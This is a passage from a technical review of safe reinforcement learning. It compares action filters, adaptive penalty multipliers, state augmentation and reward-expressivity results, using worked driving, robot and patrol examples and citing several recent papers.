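The comparison of returns is less clear. In the spaceship tasks, the original reward was 1,000 at the target and 0 everywhere else, so it could not produce a negative return. The strongly negative returns must therefore include the penalties, which makes them weak evidence of how often the penalised spaceship reached its target. A crash also ended the episode, which gave learners without the safety layer less time to find the target.

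More importantly, the experiment tested a fixed penalty, not a supervisor that adapts one. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalised margin but not the size of the penalty, though the size matters a great deal according to Massiani and colleagues' theorem. The results show that a plausible hand-made penalty can fail on tasks that a filter handles easily, but not that every reward would fail.

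*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did compare an adaptive multiplier with two filters, in simulations of pole balancing, blood-glucose control, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. The Simplex filter switches to a controller with a proven safe region when a safety margin becomes too small. The other filter projects actions, as the safety layer does, but uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states. The filter limits how fast this function may fall towards zero. The table gives the average number of violations over five runs.

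| Method | Pole balancing | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Simplex filter | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |

The multiplier had more violations than the plain learner in three tasks and about as many in the fourth. This supports the argument about delay, although the Simplex filter, unlike the multiplier, started with a safe controller derived from a model of the system. The barrier filter's result on the four-legged robot also shows that overriding actions does not by itself guarantee safety. Neither experiment included a predictive supervisor like the one Mustafa and colleagues propose.

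### When the filter's model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model, and argue that this is unavoidable because nobody can tell which actions are safe without knowing roughly what they do. Their guarantee also holds only while the system behaves as the abstraction allows. If the tank's inflow rose to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill it. In the game used to produce the shield, the controller wins as soon as the system departs from the abstraction, so the shield isn't required to keep the system safe after that.

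Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, measured what happens when a filter goes out of date. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its filter kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, which is

mass × (speed towards the obstacle)² / (2 × braking force)

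With a mass of 1, a braking force of 2 and a speed of 2, the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. If worn brakes halve the force, the vehicle needs a distance of 2, but the old filter still allows it to come within 1. Stolz and colleagues varied the mass and the forces without updating the filter, and collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy.

Putting the correct values into the filter then eliminated the collisions across the whole range of tests, without any retraining. Further training improved the policy's performance when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but otherwise made little difference. This is strong evidence for filters, because updating a few numbers replaced choosing a reward and relearning a policy.

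But the updated filter read the new mass and forces directly from the simulator. When a real road becomes wet, a person or system has to detect the change and estimate the new braking force. The filter therefore avoids the delay from choosing a new reward and relearning, but it still depends on detection. Until its values are corrected, it may approve dangerous actions without warning.

A filter can learn part of its model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) uses Gaussian processes to estimate the difference between the assumed and the observed dynamics. The filter then requires an action to be safe for every disturbance within k standard deviations of the estimate. The designer chooses k, and a bad guess can undermine safety much as it can in safe Bayesian optimisation. The filter also has a slack term that relaxes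 the safety condition, at a high penalty, so that the calculation has a solution even when no available action is safe. The filter can therefore return an unsafe action.

### Restricting the learner to safe controllers

Another approach gives the learner only safe options, so there is nothing to override. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), a learner flies a simulated quadcopter to a hovering position. It chooses from a finite list of feedback controllers instead of setting thrust directly, and the designers have certified that each controller keeps the quadcopter within a safe region.

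Tsai and colleagues ran four policies, including one that picked controllers at random, 40 times each, and no run was unsafe. The trained policy's average return was −1,873, compared with −2,353 for random choice. In these tests, safety came from the list of controllers, and learning improved only performance. Mustafa and colleagues wanted to achieve the same separation with two layers.

The proof is weaker than the experiment suggests, because it considers one controller at a time and doesn't cover switching between them. Each controller has its own safe region, and switching can in principle take a system out of all of them. In the simulation, the random policy switched about 987 times per ten-second run without a failure. The list also limits performance to what its controllers can achieve, and a change in the vehicle could invalidate their certificates as easily as it invalidates a filter.

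### Policies that depend on correction

A filter makes the system safe but may leave the policy unsafe. A post-posed shield, for example, replaces an unsafe action after the learner proposes it. If the learner credits the original action with the replacement's reward, the reward doesn't discourage it from proposing that action again. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and keep the shield on after training. If the shield later fails or goes out of date, the policy may be less safe than one that had to learn to avoid unsafe actions.

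Cao and colleagues explain why overrides also interfere with learning. Many algorithms improve a policy by calculating how a small change in its action would change the estimated return. When a filter substitutes a backup action, a small change in the proposed action doesn't change the estimated return, so the calculation gives no guidance for improving the policy. The designer can instead treat the filter as part of the environment, but then many different proposals lead to the same outcome and are hard to distinguish during learning.

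They demonstrated the problem with a cart that had to balance a pole at a target position. The backup controller always steered the cart to position 0. When the target was 0.1 or 0.2 m away, overrides became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and task performance suffered. By contrast, in one of Dalal and colleagues' spaceship tasks, the policy gradually learned the evasive manoeuvres and needed fewer corrections. This may be because the conflict was smaller, as their filter changed each action as little as possible and did not pull the spaceship towards a different goal.

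A reward change can help with this kind of conflict. On the wet road, a filter can block dangerous commands, but the policy will keep issuing commands to reach the old target speed until the supervisor lowers the target.

### Testing a reward on recorded data

Defenders of reward tuning can also reply that choosing a reward need not be slow or dangerous if the supervisor tests candidate rewards on recorded driving, as Mustafa and colleagues suggest. The test depends on predicting from the recordings how the car would move under a policy that has never driven it.

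Suppose a car's next offset is 0.9 times its current offset plus 0.5 times the steering input, but the supervisor has only a recording of two steps, not these numbers. In the first step, the car moved from an offset of 1 to 0.9 with no steering. In the second, it moved from 0 to 0.5 with a steering input of 1. To predict the next offset from an offset of 2 with a steering input of −1, the supervisor doubles the first step and subtracts the second, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3. This is correct, even though the recording doesn't include that offset and steering input.

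The calculation works only if the dynamics are linear, so that doubling the steering doubles its effect. This is no longer true once the tyres start to slip. The car must also vary its steering while recording. If the old policy had always steered by −0.5 times the offset, every recorded step would be a multiple of every other, and no combination of them could show what happens at an offset of 1 with no steering. Willems' fundamental lemma, a standard result in control theory, extends the idea to whole trajectories under similar conditions.

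For a car with four measured states and one steering input, five sufficiently different steps are enough in theory. A car that records 20 steps a second could collect them in a quarter of a second. But real measurements contain noise, so the supervisor would need many more steps to average it out. Recorded data can still shorten the search and make it safer, but something else has to protect the car while it records on the changed road.

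### Combining filters with rewards

A filter could provide that protection while the reward adapts. The simplest way to combine the two is to penalize the learner for each override. The learner gets the usual reward for the safe action the filter executes and a penalty for the action it first proposed, so it can learn that the proposal was bad without ever carrying it out. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that some unsafe actions may survive in the final policy, so the filter still has to stay on. The penalty can also reduce performance. In their larger grid world, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route.

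Emam and colleagues let the learner account for the filter's correction directly. The learner evaluates the action that the filter executed and calculates how changing its proposal would have changed that action. This restores much of the guidance that a hard override removes, but requires extra computation during training.

Cao and colleagues replace the sudden override with a gradual one. Their system, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the learner's action and a backup action. The weight on the backup rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. A learned sharpness setting determines how early the weight rises. Halfway to the boundary, the weight is about 0.38 at a sharpness of 1 and about 0.08 at 5. AutoSafe had no violations in any of the four simulated tasks, and its average return on the quadrotor was 741, compared with 17.5 for the Simplex filter. AutoSafe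 still needs a backup controller based on a good model.

How such a system sets the weight affects its safety. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) also blends a learner with a model-based controller, but adjusts the weight to maximise the estimated return. It reports safe training in simulation even when the model's parameters were off by more than 60 per cent. Cao and colleagues tested this kind of blending and found no violations in glucose control but an average of more than 47,000 on the quadrotor. They attribute such failures to basing the weight only on performance, which can give the learner control before it is safe.

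A multiplier method could also use overrides as its measured cost. The supervisor would then raise the penalty after corrected mistakes instead of real violations, so its delay would do much less harm. But a high override rate does not always mean the reward should change. In Stolz and colleagues' tests, lighter vehicles and those with stronger acceleration triggered more overrides, yet reached their goals at least as often as before.

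## Whether some reward always yields a safe policy

A supervisor that acts only through the reward can make a car safe only if some permitted reward leads the learner to a safe policy. Mustafa and colleagues assume that, in every circumstance, at least one setting of the reward parameters has a feasible optimal policy (Assumption 1 of their framework). If this assumption fails on some road, the supervisor will search for such a setting without finding one.

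Read literally, the assumption says only that a feasible policy exists, because it concerns the optimal solution of the constrained problem, which obeys the safety limits by definition. The framework also needs at least one of the permitted rewards to make a feasible policy optimal for the lower-layer learner, which ignores those limits.

Feasibility is also a weak guarantee, because it only requires some set of starting states from which the policy never breaks a limit. The car may not be in that set now. For example, a feasible policy might keep a car within its limits if it starts in the middle of its lane, but not if it is already sliding.

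The designer also fixes the range of permitted parameters in advance, from prior knowledge. But the argument for a supervisor was that designers can't foresee which circumstances cause violations. If so, they can't check that the range covers those circumstances.

### When no choice of weights can help

Under Lemma 2 of the framework, the constrained problem has no feasible solution for a given set of reward parameters if no policy can meet both the safety limits and the goal requirement from any starting state. The goal requirement is that the system comes close to its setpoint in time.

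The weights on the sub-goals appear in neither the safety limits nor the goal requirement, so if the problem is infeasible for one choice of weights, it is infeasible for every other choice with the same setpoint.

Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 50 m, and its target speed is 25 m/s with a tolerance of 1 m/s. Ignoring reaction time, its highest safe speed is √(2μg × 50), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration.

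| Road | Friction coefficient | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 26.2 m/s |
| Wet | 0.4 | 19.8 m/s |
| Icy | 0.1 | 9.9 m/s |

On the wet road, no policy can stay below 19.8 m/s and also reach the 24 m/s setpoint. A low weight on speed might make the car drive slowly enough, but it would then miss the setpoint. Lowering the setpoint to 19 m/s makes the problem feasible again. If the designer allows no setpoint below 15 m/s, Assumption 1 fails on ice.

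Moving the setpoint replaces the designer's problem with an easier one. The more freely the supervisor can move it, the easier Assumption 1 is to satisfy and the less it guarantees about the original task. Mustafa and colleagues regard a setpoint that the system can't reach safely as too ambitious. That is sensible for cruising speed in the rain, but less so for a car that has to clear a level crossing before a train arrives, because a lower target speed may be dangerous there.

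A designer could let the supervisor change the weights freely but require it to report before it moves the setpoint. The report would be ambiguous, because a failed search for weights may mean either that no policy can meet the requirements or that a suitable policy exists but no permitted weights make it optimal.

### A task that no weighting can specify

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example of the latter problem with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, the agent must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The best result is therefore a third of its time in each place. The agent can achieve this by always choosing between its two options with equal probability.

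To produce this policy with a weighted reward, the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. The full formula also subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. The table covers every combination of weights for an agent that observes only its current place.

| Weights | Best policy | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
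| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ at every opportunity | R₀ takes half the time, so R₁ or R₂ gets a quarter or less |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | No time in R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | No time in R₁ |
| Equal and above 1 | Settle in either R₁ or R₂ | No time in the other |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Avoid the place with the lower weight | No time there |
| Both exactly 1 | Any policy | Any possible division of time |

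When both weights are 1, the agent earns 1 at every step, wherever it is. The desired policy is optimal, but so is a policy that stays in R₁ forever. Assumption 1 would arguably hold for this agent, since at least one optimal policy is feasible, but the reward doesn't favor that policy over the other optimal ones.

The delivery robot has a similar tie at a multiplier of 1. Any other fixed multiplier makes the robot drive only fast or only slowly, though every multiplier above 1 keeps it within its limit.

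The same is true of single cost limits in general. A large enough multiplier makes cost outweigh everything else in the reward, so the best policy has close to the lowest possible cost and meets any limit that some policy can stay strictly below. The monitoring agent, by contrast, has two requirements that compete for its time, and a higher weight on one region takes time from the other. No choice of weights reliably produces a policy that meets both, which is worse for a safety supervisor than losing some reward.

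More complicated rewards don't solve the problem if they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that for any such reward, the optimal policies are exactly those that choose, in any proportions, from a fixed list of optimal actions in each state. The monitoring agent's best policy uses both options in every place, so a reward that makes this policy optimal must make both options optimal everywhere, and then every policy is optimal. For the same reason, no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

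An agent with memory doesn't need randomness. It can repeat the route R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, which also has it spend exactly a third of its time in each place. If the state includes the agent's position in this route, rewarding each correct step makes following the route the best policy. But the designer would have to work out the route first.

### Updating the multipliers while the policy runs

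Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multipliers to the state, which gives the agent a memory without requiring the designer to solve the task. The learner trains on many combinations of state and multipliers, receives the weighted reward for each, and learns a single policy that covers them all. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for this training.

The usual multiplier update runs only when the agent is in use. If the agent spends too little time in R₁, that region's multiplier rises. Once the multiplier is high enough, the policy switches to staying in R₁, and the multiplier falls again.

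The long-run guarantee for the standard update also applies to this procedure, with the same bound on the gap, the step size times B²/2, where B bounds the deviation from each requirement at a single step. The theorem again applies only if some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin. The monitoring agent meets this condition because it could spend 40 per cent of its time in each of R₁ and R₂.

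It also assumes that the average over each epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. This assumption is harder to satisfy because a short epoch that begins wherever the last one ended is rarely representative. An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption for sufficiently long epochs but adds another technical condition.

The proof also has a small flaw when there are several requirements. B must bound all the deviations taken together, but the theorem bounds each one separately. In R₁, the monitoring agent is ⅔ above one requirement and ⅓ below the other, so B² should be 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. With the step size of 0.5 used in the three-place experiment, the guaranteed gap is then 0.5 × (5/9)/2, or about 0.14, which is large compared with the best possible share of time in R₀, 0.33. A step size of 0.01 would reduce the gap to about 0.003, but the multipliers would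 respond more slowly.

The experiment went better than this bound suggests. Over 1,000 epochs of ten steps, the agent spent a third of its time in R₁ on average. It did so by switching between a policy that always left R₁ and one that always stayed, neither of which solves the task.

In a second experiment, an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions within it. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The requirements added up to only half of the agent's time, so it had time to spare. There was also no other reward to maximise, so the experiment doesn't test the bound on lost reward. The multipliers changed after every step, which hardly fits the assumption about representative epochs, so the method may tolerate some departure from it.

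This design avoids relearning the policy after each change in the reward, as long as the dynamics match those in training. Alternating between unsuitable policies can work for a patrol robot that has to divide its time, but not for a car that must stay in its lane at every moment.

### A fixed reward on a larger state

In recent work, the reward formula itself doesn't change. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the running total of constraint violation, z, to the state. If z′ is the total after the next step, the agent receives

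r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Φ is zero when the total z is zero or negative. It equals Λz²/(2W) for positive z up to W, and above W it rises linearly with slope Λ. With Λ = 2 and W = 100, one more unit of violation raises Φ by 0.21 when z is 10, by 1.01 when z is 50, and by 2 when z is above 100.

The slope of Φ replaces the multiplier and likewise grows with the total excess. It equals Λ/W times the total, up to a maximum of Λ. Whether the reward changes therefore depends partly on how the state is described. The weight on violations changes when only the original state is considered, but the reward formula is fixed on the larger state.

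A fixed formula makes it easier to prove how fast the agent learns, because a changing multiplier also changes the value estimates. Yu and colleagues show that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation after T steps grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average violation per step therefore falls about tenfold when the number of steps grows a hundredfold. Earlier algorithms that were practical to compute had a weaker bound, of order T^(2/3), for the same broad class of problems.

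The result covers finite sets of states and actions, with known reward and constraint functions. The designer must also know the margin by which some policy can meet the constraint and supply two numbers that describe the unknown optimal policy. In ten simulated trials of 32,000 steps on a small problem, the algorithm lost less reward and violated the constraint less than a recent multiplier-based method.

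It is less suitable for safety because its running total can become negative. An agent that has been careful for a long time could then break the limit repeatedly without penalty until it has used up this credit. That may be acceptable for a limit on power consumption, but it is harder to accept for one on near misses with pedestrians. The standard multiplier rule limits such credit by stopping at zero.

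Jiang and colleagues, who also add accumulated cost to the state, prove that a finite fixed penalty can be enough to meet a limit on expected cost. The sufficient penalty is the reward given up by never exceeding the limit, divided by a safety margin. This margin is the limit minus the highest average cost that runs within the limit can contribute under any policy. In Castellano and colleagues' toy problem, an agent can use up its whole damage budget on every run by going left exactly five times. The margin there is zero, so the theorem gives no finite penalty.

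### Why a failure penalty can still work

The monitoring example is compatible with the theorem by Massiani and colleagues that a sufficiently large failure penalty makes every optimal policy safe. That theorem concerns a set of states that the system must never enter. To avoid failure, the controller only has to choose actions that keep it among the viable states. A reward can express this rule because the rule is a list of permitted actions for each state. The requirement to spend a third of the time in R₁ can't be written as such a list, because the right action depends on how much time the agent has already spent there.

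The guarantee no longer holds if the limit allows any risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a fatal one that earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, they calculate that the agent can take the fatal action with a probability of 10 per cent. The agent always takes the fatal action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good. A designer can still get a safe agent with a higher penalty, but loses the reward that the permitted risk would have earned.

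A fixed reward can work for lane keeping, since the constraint "always within 1 m of the centre" applies at every moment. Under the theorem's assumptions, some failure penalty would make every optimal policy keep the car in its lane whenever that is possible. But in the framework by Mustafa and colleagues, a failure penalty isn't among the parameters the supervisor can change.

### The limits of quadratic rewards

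The supervisor can change only the setpoint and the weights on squared errors and squared steering. For linear dynamics like those of the simulated car, the best policy under such a reward is always a linear rule, in which the steering angle is the sum of the state errors, each multiplied by a fixed number, plus a constant that depends on the setpoint.

A driver on a slippery road might want to steer gently near the lane centre and much more firmly near the edge. No choice of weights produces that policy, because it isn't linear. A penalty for leaving the lane could, since it would matter most near the edge.

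The weight matrices are also diagonal, which rules out terms that multiply one error by another. Suppose the car is 0.8 m to the left of the centre with a heading error of 0.1 radians. At the original weights, the penalty for these two errors is 10 × 0.64 + 10 × 0.01 = 6.5, whether the car points back towards the centre or further away from it. A term that multiplied the two errors could increase the penalty for pointing away. The learner still accounts for the car's direction when it predicts future errors, but the supervisor has fewer ways to adjust how strongly the car responds.

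The lane-changing simulation is therefore limited evidence for Assumption 1, because it suggests only that suitable weights existed after one particular change in a linear model. A designer could make the assumption more plausible by adding a failure penalty and products of errors to the permitted parameters, but this would make the search larger.

### What rewards can express in general

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study which tasks in a finite environment can be expressed by a reward that depends only on states and actions, not on history. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses the task if it makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse.

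Some simple tasks fail this test. Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, and must choose a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is also optimal. The task "always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses such counterexamples and connects them to the requirement that the reward use the same state as the original environment.

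These failures also occur in randomly sampled tasks. Abel and colleagues sampled tasks in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of the tasks. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment.

Their definition is stricter than a safety supervisor needs, because the supervisor only has to make one acceptable policy optimal, not all of them. If the designer knows a deterministic safe policy, a reward of 0 for following it and −1 for any other action makes it optimal. In this sense, some reward yields a safe policy whenever such a policy exists. But a designer who knows the policy could install it directly, without a learner or a supervisor.

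They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This supports changing the reward when the environment changes, at least for some tasks. The designer can use a version of the algorithm to check whether one reward is enough for a finite list of known environments with the same states and actions.

If the assumptions behind the finite-penalty theorem hold in every environment on the list, avoiding failure doesn't by itself require changing the reward between environments. Each environment has a minimum penalty, and any penalty above the largest of these works in all of them. The learner may still need a new policy when the road changes, but it can learn that policy from the same reward.

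## When the reward has to be changed, and whether the supervisor can tell

A change in the road does not always require a change in the reward. If the learner's policy stays within the limit under the old reward, the supervisor should leave that reward alone. If no policy can stay within the limit, new weights will not help. *Conflict-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that methods with predefined performance functions and safe sets can guarantee safety and performance only for a single circumstance. That claim is too strong, because one reward can be right for a range of conditions. The supervisor has to notice when conditions leave that range.

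### Three regimes for the delivery robot

The delivery robot's fast policy earns a reward of 10 at an average cost of 5, and its slow policy earns 6 at a cost of 1. The cost limit d determines whether the supervisor has to act.

If d is 5 or more, the fast policy complies. The robot would choose it without any penalty, so the best multiplier is zero.

If d is between 1 and 5, the robot breaks the limit unless the supervisor intervenes. At a multiplier of 1 the two policies tie, and the best mixture of them has an average cost of exactly d.

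If the limit d is below 1, even the slow policy breaks it. With d = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.05 in every epoch of slow driving and never stops rising.

The dual function gives the same three cases. For a multiplier λ, it is the larger of 10 − (5 − d)λ for the fast policy and 6 + (d − 1)λ for the slow one. When d is above 5, both scores rise with λ, so the minimum is at λ = 0. When d is between 1 and 5, the fast policy's score falls and the slow policy's rises, so the minimum is where they meet, at λ = 1. When d is below 1, both scores fall without limit as λ grows, so there is no minimum.

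In practice, the limit usually stays the same while conditions change. The table keeps the limit at 6 and the rewards unchanged, but multiplies both costs, as rain or ice might.

| Road | Cost of fast policy | Cost of slow policy | Best policy within a limit of 6 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 | 1 | Fast | 0 |
| Wet | 10 | 2 | Even mixture of fast and slow | 0.5 |
| Icy | 40 | 8 | None | Grows without end |

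The original reward remains the right one until costs rise by 20 per cent. New reward weights stop helping once costs are more than six times their original level.

The general rule behind the first two rows is complementary slackness. If π* is the best policy within the limit and λ* is the best multiplier, then

λ* ≥ 0, C(π*) ≤ d, and λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0

The product is zero only if the multiplier is zero or the cost is exactly at the limit. With several constraints, the rule applies to each separately, so a robot may need a penalty on near misses but none on battery use.

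The proof is short when the duality gap is zero and a best multiplier λ* exists. The dual function at λ* then equals R(π*), the best reward within the limit. It is also at least as large as the Lagrangian of π* at λ*, which is R(π*) − λ*(C(π*) − d). Since π* meets the limit, the subtracted term λ*(C(π*) − d) cannot be positive, so the Lagrangian is at least R(π*). The Lagrangian therefore equals R(π*), and the subtracted term is zero.

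A cost at the limit doesn't prove that the robot needs a penalty. When the limit is exactly 5, the fast policy has no slack, yet the best multiplier is still zero.

### What the multiplier reveals

The supervisor can tell which regime it is in by whether the multiplier stays at zero, settles at a positive value or keeps growing, but only after a while. With a limit of 3, the robot's multiplier climbs for five epochs before it reaches 1. With a limit of 0.5, it also climbs at first, and the supervisor can't tell from those early epochs that it will never stop climbing.

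A designer can set a ceiling on the multiplier in advance. Suppose some policy earns reward R and stays below the limit by a margin s. Its Lagrangian at the correct multiplier λ* is R + λ*s, which cannot exceed R*, the best reward within the limit. So λ* is at most (R* − R)/s. For the robot with a limit of 3, the slow policy has a margin of 2, so the ceiling is (8 − 6)/2 = 1, which equals the correct multiplier.

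A designer who knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 10, and believes that some policy has a margin of 2, can set the multiplier's ceiling at 5. If the multiplier rises above 5 and stays there for longer than overshoot can explain, probably no policy has that margin. But this test relies on violations that have already happened.

### The alarm rule of the 2021 framework

Mustafa and colleagues try to detect earlier when a new reward is needed. They use predicted fitness, which is low when the supervisor expects the car to stay safe. Their rule combines a surprise test with a comparison against a library of safe fitness functions.

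The surprise signal is

predicted fitness now − predicted fitness T seconds later − observed contribution during those T seconds

The difference between the two predictions is the model's estimate of what those T seconds contribute. The observed contribution comes from the car's actual safety margins. Once the model has learned the fitness function, the signal should stay near zero. The supervisor sums the signal over a time window and compares the total with a threshold, so a single noisy reading does not set off the alarm.

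If the total passes the threshold, the supervisor infers a fitness function for the new situation. If nothing it can observe explains the change, it relearns its model before inferring the function.

The supervisor then uses the library test to check whether the new situation is dangerous. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current fitness function and each one in the library, the same library it uses to judge candidate rewards. If any is close enough, the supervisor treats the car as safe despite the change.

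The supervisor should look for a new reward when both recent safety margins differ from the predictions by more than a threshold over the window and the current fitness function is too far from everything in the library.

Without the library test, the supervisor would search for a new reward after every unexpected change, including harmless ones. Mustafa and colleagues say the supervisor could work this way, and that the test is meant to make adaptation less frequent. Without the surprise test, the supervisor could keep comparing an outdated fitness function with the library. That function would still look safe because it describes the road before the change.

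### Why the printed rule needs correcting

The formula in the preprint doesn't match this description. Its condition requires both surprise and distance from the library at all times, and according to the text, adaptation starts whenever that condition is violated. A calm drive on a familiar road violates it immediately, so the supervisor would start searching when nothing is wrong.

The text also states that the supervisor adapts when fitness is below a threshold, which would be when the car is safe.

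The surprise signal also has the wrong sign. Suppose the car has a steady margin of 0.5, the discount rate is 0.5 per second and T is one second. With the missing discount factor restored, the expected contribution is 1.73. If the margin falls to 0.1 for that second, the observed contribution is 3.77 and the surprise is about −2. If the margin rises to 2, the contribution is 0.64 and the surprise is about +1.1. The printed test fires when the total exceeds a positive threshold, which can happen when the car is safer than expected but not when it is in more danger. Reversing the sign would fix this.

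Even with these corrections, the rule does not fire when the model correctly predicts that a policy will leave the lane, because there is no surprise, however high the predicted fitness is. The supervisor could catch such policies by also checking the level of predicted fitness. The rule may also miss gradual changes. If the model keeps relearning as the tyres wear, the surprise in each window may stay small while the car moves steadily away from the library.

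The lane-changing simulation offers little evidence about the rule, since its only change is harmful. Without a harmless change, it doesn't test whether the library comparison prevents unnecessary searches.

### Triggers in later systems

In MMOSRL, the system by Yang and colleagues, a normalised survival score triggers the reward change. A test on the level of safety can respond to expected danger as well as to surprises, and normalising the score makes it easier to use one threshold for different tasks. In the densest simulated traffic, MMOSRL's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, and its collision rate was 2.8 points lower. But these figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the trigger contributed.

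*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a system that rebuilds its safety constraints at every step from the current and predicted context, without using an alarm. In the tests, a car had to merge onto a motorway, and the context consisted of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. In denser traffic, for example, the system can require a larger gap to the car ahead.

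LILAC+ also estimates whether it can adapt in time. It divides how fast it predicts the context will change by how fast it estimates the agent can adapt safely. It bases the second number on the largest recent change it handled without a fallback action. If the ratio is above 1, the system tightens its constraints before the change arrives.

The ratio also affects how much of the remaining safety budget the system allows for each step. Suppose the car may incur a further cost of 10 over the next 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. If predicted risk and a ratio of 1.5 together raise the divisor from 1 to 2.5, the system allows only 0.1 / 2.5 = 0.04 for the current step.

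| Method | Violations | Average reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints removed about 97 per cent of the violations. Adaptation, in LILAC+, removed two thirds of the rest, although the car kept less clearance than with fixed constraints. This suggests that adaptation helped by making the car cautious at the right moments rather than simply more cautious overall.

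But the context detector read traffic density and the other conditions directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore tests what a supervisor can do once it knows the conditions, and provides little evidence about whether it can detect them. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the constraints may be wrong if detection fails or the change is abrupt. The tests used LILAC+ as a safety layer around the learner, so the results are more relevant to action filters than to reward tuning, although the design allows the same constraints to be added to the reward as penalties.

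### Intervening too often or too rarely

When the delivery robot's policy lagged three epochs behind its multiplier, the supervisor overcorrected and the multiplier swung between 0.2 and 1.6. Less frequent updates make the reward steadier but lengthen the first run of violations. If the supervisor updates the multiplier only every fourth epoch, after the learner has caught up, the multiplier eventually alternates between 0.8 and 1, and the robot exceeds its limit for four epochs at a time instead of seven. But it also exceeds the limit in every one of the first 23 epochs, compared with the first eight before.

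*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off when a language model corrected a learner that switches connections in a simulated power grid. At regular intervals during training, the language model reviews past actions whose reward fell below a threshold and proposes alternatives. The simulator runs each valid alternative, and the learner trains on both the result and the original experience.

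A threshold of 0.3 gave the best reward and the longest survival of the grid. At 0.1 the language model corrected too few actions to help much, while at 0.5 and above it corrected so many that learning became unstable. Reviewing past actions every 200 training steps worked best. More frequent reviews caused oscillations, and reviews every 800 to 1,000 steps left bad behaviour uncorrected for too long.

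In this study, the language model influences the learner's actions, and only during training. It never changes the reward function. The results are therefore only an imperfect analogy for reward tuning, because a new reward replaces the learner's goal, while an extra example leaves it unchanged. They do suggest that a designer should test how often to intervene instead of assuming that more supervision is better.

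### Hazards outside the measure

The supervisor can react only to hazards that affect what it measures. A multiplier of zero means that the listed cost is within its limit, but does not show whether unlisted costs are acceptable. In the power-grid study, a low reward triggers a review. The reward formula favours efficient operation close to the planned generation, while overloaded lines and abnormal voltages count towards a separate cost. An efficient action that overloads a line could therefore escape review under that formula, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe the reward as including penalties for such problems.

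Other hazards show up in the measure, but too late. Mustafa and colleagues want the supervisor to learn fitness quickly so that the car never reaches an "irreversible crisis", a state from which no action can keep it safe. Suppose a car at 20 m/s starts braking 35 m before a stationary lorry. On a dry road it needs about 29 m to stop, so it stops 6 m short. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it needs about 51 m. The collision therefore became unavoidable 16 m before the car began to brake, when the distance to the lorry was still about 51 m, well above zero.

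The surprise signal may give no warning in this case. A car driving straight at a steady speed moves much the same way on wet and dry roads, so its safety margins match the predictions until it brakes. The supervisor would need another source of information, such as a rain sensor, or would have to test the grip by braking lightly while there is still room to stop.

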